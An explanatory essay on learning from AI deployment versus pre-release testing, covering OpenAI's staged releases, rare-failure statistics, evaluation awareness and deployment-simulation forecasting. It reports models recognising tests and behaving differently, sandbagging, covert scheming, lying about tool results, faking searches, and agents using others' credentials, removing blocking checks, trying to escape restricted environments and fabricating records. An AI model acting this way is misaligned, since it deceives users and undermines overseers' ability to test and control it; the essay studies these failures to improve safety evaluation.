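# Learning from deployment in AI safety, and the limits of judging safety in advance

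## The case for learning from deployment, and where it came from

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of AI systems to real users, learning from the problems that appear, and applying the lessons to both the current system and the next one. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." It argued that no amount of research and testing lets a developer predict all the good uses people will find for a system, or all the ways they will abuse it, so some of the learning has to happen after release.

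In the same statement, OpenAI said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4, then its newest system, safer before releasing it. It was not offering learning from deployment as a substitute for testing. The disagreement is over whether the faults that likely remain after such work are a reason to release early and carefully or to hold back.

### The basic terms

A *model* is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer writes out. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Training adjusted the model's 1.5 billion parameters, which are its internal numbers. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise and translate in a rudimentary way, though nobody had trained it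 for those tasks. Foresight is hard partly because developers find out what a model can do largely by trying it.

An *evaluation* is a test of a system's abilities or behaviour, usually a fixed set of tasks with a score. *Red-teaming* is less structured. People act as attackers or troublesome users and look for ways to make the system misbehave. In *monitoring*, the developer checks real activity for signs of misuse or malfunction once people are using the system.

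*Deployment* means putting a system to real work, with or without a public launch. A company deploys a new model internally when its own engineers hand their work to it, and externally when it gives the model to customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the industry's earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with the risks of deploying finished models, and that developers now also have to examine what happens while a model is still in development. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported the remark, along with OpenAI's new practice of preparing a written safety case before some of its training runs.

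### Five premises and a separate claim

OpenAI's statements run several claims together. The argument for learning from deployment needs five of them:

1. Developers cannot foresee every failure before release.
2. Real use reveals failures that developers did not foresee.
3. Developers can repair those failures in time.
4. Failures in early systems do less harm than failures in later ones would.
5. The lessons carry over to the next system.

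The easiest part of the case to accept is that foresight is limited. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never perfectly match actual use. OpenAI had just found failures during limited internal use that its evaluations had missed. But this limit alone is not a reason to release a system, since someone who accepts it could just as easily decide to wait. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had raised this objection in 2025, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that a developer with enough doubt about whether a system is safe to deploy would be acting very strangely if it embraced that doubt by deploying anyway, especially if it could not undo the deployment.

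Deployment reveals a fault only if somebody notices it and tells people who can act. Customers may well complain about a chatbot's absurd answers, but propagandists have every reason to keep quiet about good ones. When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. An absence of reports is evidence of safety only to the extent that the company would have learned of misuse if it had occurred. Deployment can still reveal problems that nobody predicted. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that misuse of its models often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

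Whether a problem is fixed in time depends partly on who holds the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off for everyone, but it loses that ability once it publishes the model's *weights*, the parameter values needed to run a copy. Even with full control, the company needs time to fix a problem after the first harm. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports an objection to OpenAI's approach based on this delay. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them.

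The premise about stakes appears in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote that it hoped deploying weaker versions first would minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right", and let people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". It also accepted that the balance of benefit and harm could shift, and said it would then significantly change its plans. Its examples of what might shift the balance included help to malicious actors and an unsafe race between developers, but it did not say how large any of these would have to be.

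OpenAI itself has qualified the claim that lessons from one model carry over to the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, it called insights from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future systems and training methods. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He noted that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones.

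Each of these premises can fail while the others hold. Users may find a fault in a model with public weights within hours, but the developer still cannot recall the copies. A fault that an engineer could fix in an afternoon may go unnoticed for a year. A company may find and fix every fault in one system, then replace it with one built so differently that the old fixes don't apply. So evidence for one premise is not evidence for the others. A long list of bugs that a developer found and fixed during deployment is good evidence that faults can be found and fixed, but almost no evidence that the next system's failures will do as little harm.

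OpenAI also defends gradual release on social grounds. In 2023 it wrote that people must have time to adjust to increasingly capable AI and that everyone affected should have a say in its development. OpenAI says gradual release lets the public and policymakers form views from first-hand experience and gives governments time to write rules. This argument depends on how fast people and institutions learn, not on whether deployment reveals faults, so it could hold even if the technical argument fails, and vice versa.

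The weak point of this argument is that a release meant to give the public more time to adapt may leave it with less. In Mowshowitz's account, ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a huge rise in spending on AI and interest in it, and to bring OpenAI capital. If that is right, the release that introduced the public to the technology also sped up the changes the public has to adapt to.

### GPT-2 and the GPT-3 API

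When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it withheld the full model because it worried that people would use it for fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing on a large scale. It published a much smaller version instead, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right. MIT Technology Review recounted that in May 2019 OpenAI recast its refusal to release the full model as a "staged release". The term now usually means widening access to one system in steps, but OpenAI used it to mean releasing successively larger models from one family: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

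Outside partners studied the models between releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small size of the last increase was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but judged the detector too inaccurate to rely on alone.

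These were real decision points, at least on paper. In August OpenAI said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to release the largest one. But by then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay it could gain by holding back shrank each month. It also could not take back a version that people had already downloaded, so staging only let it choose whether to release the next larger model.

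Little of what OpenAI learned about GPT-2 came from public use. The credibility scores, the propaganda and the detector came from deliberate studies, several on versions the public did not yet have. The main evidence from public use was the absence of known abuse. GPT-2 is therefore better evidence that pauses between releases give researchers time to work than that public use uncovers faults research misses.

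In June 2020 OpenAI released its next system, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API). Customers sent text to a model on OpenAI's computers and received text back, without getting a copy of the model. OpenAI (2020) explained that it was starting with a private trial because it could not anticipate every consequence. OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live and said it would cut off customers whose uses caused harm. The company wrote that because nobody could easily predict what people would do with the models, it felt "inherently safer" to broaden access over time than to publish a model whose access it could never adjust.

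That was one of three reasons it gave. The first it listed was money, since sales would help pay for its research, and another was that the models were too large and costly for most organisations to run. Safety and revenue favoured the same choice, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which one drove it. Mowshowitz thinks every developer's case for iterative deployment is primarily a business one, and that the safety case happens to agree with it for now. A developer with a financial interest can still be right, but that interest affects how much weight outsiders should give its own judgement that the benefits still outweigh the risks.

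Toby Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats the GPT-2 release and the GPT-3 platform both as trials of new ways to share work that the developers thought risky. OpenAI later made the practice a general principle. Aleksander Madry, speaking for the company to a US Senate forum, defined iterative deployment as "careful deployment of successively more powerful AI systems" and credited it with much of OpenAI's understanding of AI safety.

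### The 2025 statement and Brundage's objection

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it used to picture the arrival of AGI as a single moment, when systems would jump from toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous" world, developers can only practice for that moment, by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI's example of this older thinking was GPT-2. The company now expected a "continuous" world, in which the first AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In that world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment helps safety. Whether progress is continuous is a separate dispute.

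Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, co-wrote the 2019 announcement. He praised most of the new statement but rejected its account of the history. In posts that Nolan quoted, he wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because the company released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of that rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

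The documents of 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI explained its caution then by the harm people might do with GPT-2 itself, and in May it described staged release as a way to give people time to assess the models and the effects of each stage. But by November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case that developers of future powerful models could use. That was a kind of rehearsal for more dangerous systems, though one can rehearse for them without expecting them to arrive suddenly.

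Altman has since accepted the continuity that Brundage insisted on. In *Our principles*, an essay from April 2026, Altman (2026) credited the fear about GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, though he still called that fear "misplaced" in retrospect. That judgment relies on hindsight. OpenAI released the model in steps because it did not know in February 2019 how people would use it. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, summarised an essay in which Jack Clark, another author of the announcement, looked back on the decision. Clark borrowed a lesson from financial trading, that a person can be right about what is coming and still be badly wrong about when.

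Brundage cared about the history because he saw the statement as setting up a burden of proof. Concerns would count as alarmist, and a developer would keep shipping unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. But if some dangers come to light only in use, there can be no overwhelming evidence of them beforehand, so a developer following this rule would not act on any of them before release.

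OpenAI did not state that rule. It said in the same document that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might confine riskier models to trusted users or closed settings. Brundage's complaint was about the account's slant, which readers can reasonably judge differently. Mowshowitz, who supported iterative deployment for the systems of 2025, said it can be great only if the developer uses it in part to work out when to stop.

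Altman's statements in 2026 differ on who bears the burden of proof. His April essay promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax constraints as evidence came in. At the end of November, he called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may outstrip people, which could loosen as confidence in safety measures grows (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both statements place the burden on whoever wants to go further. But less than two weeks before the November call, Altman had answered questions about OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of several companies. He called the break-ins learning experiences and said that the only way his company knows to make the technology safe is to confront reality, according to a Chinese account of the event (凤凰网, 2026, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*). In 2023, OpenAI had called learning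 from use "a critical component" of safety. Calling it the only way is a much stronger claim, and it leaves very little role for testing before release.

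## What testing and analysis before release can and cannot show

Testing before release lets developers find and fix many faults. It is much harder to show through testing that a serious failure is rare enough to accept, and the first obstacle is the number of tests required.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a developer runs *n* test conversations with a model and none goes wrong. Let *p* be the true chance that any one conversation goes wrong. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean result unlikely, so the developer can look for the rate at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

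(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes all *n* tests in a run, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such runs would have no failures.

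After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't tell from this test. To bring the bound down to three failures a day, the developer would need 100 million test conversations without a failure.

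How large a test needs to be depends on how rare the failure must be. A test of 10,000 conversations is large enough to show that a chatbot is seldom rude, but far too small to show that it will almost never help somebody make a weapon.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure.

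Measuring a failure rate precisely takes even longer than showing that it is below some limit, because testers have to observe enough failures to count. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for researchers to estimate their death rate to within 20 per cent. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, about 96 people would die over that distance.

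*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, addressed this problem a generation earlier for programs that keep aircraft in the air. A common target for such programs is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show that a program meets this target, by the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

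Butler and Finelli also showed that two obvious alternatives don't avoid the long testing. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers fix bugs and extend the trend, but gathering enough data to reach such low rates also takes far too long. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a tiny failure rate for the combination, but the result is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had shown that separate teams make some of the same mistakes. To prove that a given set of versions fails independently enough, engineers would have to test the combination for as long as they would have tested a single program.

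A developer who uses a monitor to check a model's replies faces the same difficulty. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply in one of every thousand conversations, and the monitor missed one in a thousand harmful replies when tested separately. Harmful replies will get through in one conversation in a million only if this model's harmful replies are no harder to spot than those in the monitor's test. Checking that rate directly would take about three million conversations in which no harmful reply got through.

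Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, derived a similar limit in a different way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone with no prior knowledge of a system might start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. If the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, Bayes' rule gives a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) that it will run for another *s* hours without failing. On this evidence alone, a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of failing during the next year. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the chatbot has an even chance of completing the next 10,000 without one, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the next 100 million without one.

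Engineers usually know more than that. The design may be simple, or similar programs may have a good record. But Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody can believe in a one-in-a-billion failure rate after a test of practical length unless they more or less believed in it before. In that case, the test adds little to the reasons they already had.

Much of the appeal of learning from deployment is that it quickly provides a much larger sample than testing can. A popular service has more conversations in a day than most developers will ever write as tests. But every failure in deployment happens to somebody, and a day without reported failures lowers the upper bound on the failure rate only if people would have noticed the failures.

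### When test conditions differ from use

The rule of three assumes that each test conversation is an independent draw from the same mix of conversations that users will have. Test sets often violate this assumption. If testers write 10,000 conversations as variations on 100 scripts, and every variation on a script turns out the same way, they have only 100 independent tests. The upper bound is then 3 in 100 rather than 3 in 10,000.

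A mismatch between the conversations tested and the conversations users have is a worse problem, because more testing of the same kind does not fix it. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is of a kind the developer never thought to test, perhaps in a language none of the testers speak, and the model fails in a tenth of those. It then fails in one conversation in a thousand, or 100,000 a day out of 100 million. The developer's 10,000 clean tests had put the ceiling at 30,000 failures a day. A million clean tests from the same set would lower that ceiling to 300, but the model would still fail 100,000 times a day. De Havilland's fatigue test of the Comet airliner misled its engineers in a similar way, because earlier overloading had toughened the test cabin.

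Developers also deliberately test models on prompts unlike those in ordinary use, both in red-teaming and by reusing prompts that have caused problems before. Doing well on these prompts is better evidence of safety than the same score on everyday questions, but a model that fails on some of them may still fail very rarely in use. Estimating that failure rate from the score requires knowing how often real users send similar prompts.

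*A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this problem evaluation-deployment mismatch. In its example, a model designs and builds a company's security systems in a test, believing the work is real. Even if the model behaves exactly as it would in that job, the result can mislead a developer who then uses the model for a different job in cybersecurity.

### Models that recognise a test

Current AI models, unlike a flight-control program in a simulated aircraft, can often tell to some extent whether their situation is real, and some behave differently as a result. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test *evaluation awareness*. It breaks the assumption that test conditions match those in deployment, and the problem is particularly awkward because being tested is itself one of the conditions.

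The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* (2025) reports an early attempt to measure how well models recognize tests. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of *agents*, systems that carry out a task by taking many actions themselves, such as running programs. The models also labeled too many transcripts as tests, so some of their apparent skill at spotting tests came from a bias toward that answer.

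A model's behaviour can change when it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, trained two models not to withhold or distort information that mattered to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of such covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3. OpenAI warned that growing awareness of tests might confound the result. Experiments described by Hobbhahn (2025) in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* support this concern. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being in a test and fell when they increased it. At least part of the good behaviour in such tests therefore depended on the model recognising them as tests.

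Models can learn to recognise tests without being taught to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) looks back at how o3 developed. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task will be scored or overseen instead of about the task itself. One stretch of o3's training rewarded ability and included no tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend). Over that stretch, the share of separate alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI's explanation is that working out what earns a reward is useful in almost any scored task. If so, training that makes models more capable will also tend to make them harder to test.

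By 2026, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, was affecting real safety assessments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the safety report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had tested an early version and said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because of evaluation awareness. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, and that a model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous abilities.

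Researchers mostly detect whether a model is aware of being tested by reading its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. This method misses any awareness that affects a model's behavior without appearing in that reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that most of the openly available models it surveyed almost never mentioned being in a test. Researchers can't tell from this alone whether those models failed to recognize the tests or recognized them without mentioning it.

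#### Which way the error runs

Developers can't assume that a model behaves better when it thinks somebody is watching, or treat its test score as a best case. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) describe a test at OpenAI that put agents on long tasks and checked whether they heeded warnings they came across. They compared the results with similar moments in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models they studied heeded warnings less often in the test than in real work.

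Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gaps ran from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the agents wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones. Agents that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time. The rate was only 22.8 per cent among agents that thought the test was about resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Those agents had a reason to ignore a genuine warning if they took it for a planted instruction.

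Hsu and Arnesen tested this by changing what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real purpose, or a false one, moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. This is good evidence that a wrong guess can lower a score, but weaker evidence that wrong guesses explain the whole gap, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, which may have been easier.

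Other work supports the idea that a model's guess about the purpose of a test affects its behavior more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested does. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of whether it could follow instructions than as a test of its limits.

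But there is also evidence for the familiar worry that models behave better when they detect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. When told in a line at the top that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it did so in 7 per cent. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative, but the fall from 34 to 7 per cent is hard to attribute to chance.

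*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model behaved worse under observation. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly made tasks that rewarded cheating. In ordinary conversation, the model still refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it complied with such requests when the researchers put a grader in plain view and told it that somebody would grade the result.

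Evaluation awareness can make a score too high or too low, and the error can change from one version of a model to the next, so a developer cannot correct for it by lowering every score by a standard amount. Scores are most reliable for comparing models. In December 2026 OpenAI reported that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore have relied on the test to choose between two versions, but not to estimate how often the chosen version would ignore a warning.

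*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) surveys possible remedies. Developers can keep information about tests out of the training data, directly suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, or make tests more like real use. OpenAI has gone furthest with the last approach, building its tests from real use.

### Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

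Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. It works like this:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has stripped out identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
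2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Another model, working from fixed instructions, labels each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur after release.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations and compare the two figures.

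Most safety tests lack the fifth step. A forecast of 20 hateful replies per 100,000 can turn out to be wrong, but a score of 94 per cent on a set of difficult prompts can't, because it doesn't predict anything.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some involving disallowed content, such as extremist or sexual material, and others involving misalignment, such as lying about what a software tool had returned. They fixed their forecasts for the last version, GPT-5.4, before looking at the outcomes. For the earlier versions, they worked backwards from conversations already on record.

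The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main published figures use the April forecasts, which could not have been influenced by the results but came too late to inform the decision to release. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform either of the team's comparison methods.

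One of those methods was Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports scores on this set when it releases a model. The other method was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

| Comparison | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, disallowed content, where the real rate moved at least 1.5-fold | right in 12 of 13 cases | Challenging Prompts: right in 7 of 13 |
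| Direction of change, all disallowed-content comparisons | right in 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: right in 16 of 27 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, disallowed content | closer in 6 of 9 | Challenging Prompts: closer in 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, all kinds | closer in 11 of 20 | Previous model's rates: closer in 9 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 rates that moved at least 1.5-fold | closer in 8 of 11 | Previous model's rates: closer in 3 of 11 |

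The headline comparison of 92 per cent against 54 per cent comes from the top row, which pools three model changes. It covers only disallowed content because the Challenging Prompts do not test for misalignment. With misalignment included, Deployment Simulation got the direction of large changes right 84 per cent of the time.

Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism. None of the four models produced any extremist content on those prompts, so the test showed no change from one model to the next. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. As the rule of three implies, a test can keep returning zero while the real rate changes by a large factor.

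On the statistical score that OpenAI's team had chosen beforehand, Deployment Simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model's rates would match the previous model's. But many of the rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for those the old rate was a hard prediction to beat. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7.

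Two of the misalignment forecasts show how much the method's accuracy varied. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that this rate would triple to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. GPT-5.2 had also stated as fact, 268 times per 100,000 replies, things that its own reasoning marked as untrue. The simulation predicted that this rate would fall to 127 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 322.

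The method does best where rates changed a lot, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about, but nobody knows which cases those are until after release. Before then, a developer who sees a forecast of a threefold rise has to decide whether the model has got worse or the simulation has gone wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors cast doubt on the other forecasts, and says its largest errors are roughly ten times the median.

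The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to the simulation. When they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without this fault. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was its main cause, a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT.

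Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new behaviours. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, the automated audit detected it. However, this is a single, fairly common behaviour found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence that the audit would detect others.

#### What replaying conversations leaves out

Deployment Simulation makes test conditions much closer to real ones. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every set of conventional tests as tests. Conversations written by real users contain few of the cues that reveal a test.

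Simulated conversations are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. OpenAI reports that it could not measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

Finding a new kind of failure is harder than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour and found none. If one occurrence were enough for the audit to detect a new behaviour, the rule of three would put the upper bound on that behaviour's rate at 3 in 700,000. But they assumed that reliable detection would take ten occurrences, and they allowed for as many as ten new behaviours at once, which raises the bound to about 20 in 700,000, or one in 35,000. At 100 million replies a day, a new kind of misbehaviour could occur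 almost 2,900 times a day without exceeding that bound.

The sample also left out business customers, people using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had chosen a temporary chat or kept their data out of training. The researchers say their rates best represent the users who remained. The sample may underrepresent people planning crimes, who seem more likely than most to choose a temporary chat.

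Above all, the method needs records of an earlier deployment. A company with no product has no conversations to replay, and outsiders can't access other companies' records. To test what outsiders might achieve with public data, Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts picked the better behaved of two models 64 per cent of the time. Even WildChat came from deployment, since its creators gathered it by giving people free access to ChatGPT.

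Old conversations also reflect what people asked of old models. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, users will ask for it, but the records will hold few such requests. Williams and colleagues caution that their results across the GPT-5 series do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Deployment Simulation is therefore evidence that lessons can carry over from one release to the next, on Trager's condition that little has changed between them.

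### Agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A chatbot's reply depends on the conversation, which the developer has on file. An agent may make hundreds of calls to outside tools during a job, to read files, run programs and query websites, and its next step depends on the results. By the time of the test, the files and websites have changed. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would solve that problem but would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict.

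Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. At first, a model shown the real and simulated versions of the same episode mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the record of the original job, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some live services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent that guessing would produce.

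That result shows that GPT-5.4, the judge, could not tell the difference. A stronger model might be able to. OpenAI itself wrote in December 2026 that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a setting is artificial, and that models are getting better at noticing them. A new generation of models may recognize a simulation that the previous one did not, so developers have to recheck its realism each time.

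Even a faithful sample of real jobs can also miss rare and dangerous failures. OpenAI's other approach is to search for them deliberately. It gives what it calls auditor agents a large amount of computing power to try to make another model misbehave. An auditor can change the task or the surroundings, watch what the model does, and adjust its next attempt. OpenAI reports that its auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to break out of a restricted environment to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

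An auditor that keeps changing the test conditions until a model fails can find in an afternoon a fault that would take years to appear in a random sample. But because the auditor searches for conditions that cause failure, its findings do not show how often the model would fail in ordinary work. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the model may be safe or the auditor may not have tried the conditions that would expose a fault.

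### What analysis before release does well

Tests work best when the developer knows what to look for. If a model used to delete files without permission in one attempt out of ten, 300 attempts without such a deletion after a repair are enough to show that the rate under those conditions is now below about 1 in 100. The developer can easily repeat the test on every later version to check that the fault has not come back. OpenAI's tests for its GPT-6.2 models cover known failings, including getting round restrictions, hiding obstacles from users and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI built new tests from failures it had just seen in internal use.

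Bad results are also much easier to interpret than good ones. After ten thousand test conversations without a failure, a widely used model could still fail thousands of times a day, but a single conversation in which it explains how to make a nerve agent proves that it can do so. The developer can act on that result without estimating how often the failure occurs. A developer who skips testing and relies on users to find such faults gives up the chance to learn of them before a customer can misuse the answers.

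Reasoning about a system's design can sometimes rule out a failure that no number of trials could rule out. An agent with no means of reaching a database cannot delete the records in it, however rarely it might try. This holds in every conversation, including kinds nobody has thought of, and whether or not the model has recognised a test, but only if the barrier actually blocks access. Some of the models that OpenAI's auditors caught had used other people's credentials, so an engineer who relies on an agent's lack of a password must also make sure that none is within its reach.

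## How real use exposes a fault and leads to a repair

When testing misses a fault, the developer may still learn of it from use. Six things then have to happen:

1. Exposure: somebody uses the system in conditions that bring out the fault.
2. Detection: somebody notices the fault, and the news reaches people who can act on it.
3. Diagnosis: the developer works out what caused it.
4. Repair: the developer changes the model, the safeguards around it or the rules for using it.
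5. Checking the repair: the developer finds out whether the change worked and whether it did any damage of its own.
6. Telling others: the developer informs users, other developers and governments.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a shorter sequence for what it calls critical safety incidents: (1) detection and triage, (2) investigation, mitigation and response, and (3) external reporting. The second stage is worth splitting up because a company can stop a fault from doing harm without knowing its cause, and can change a model without finding out whether the change helped.

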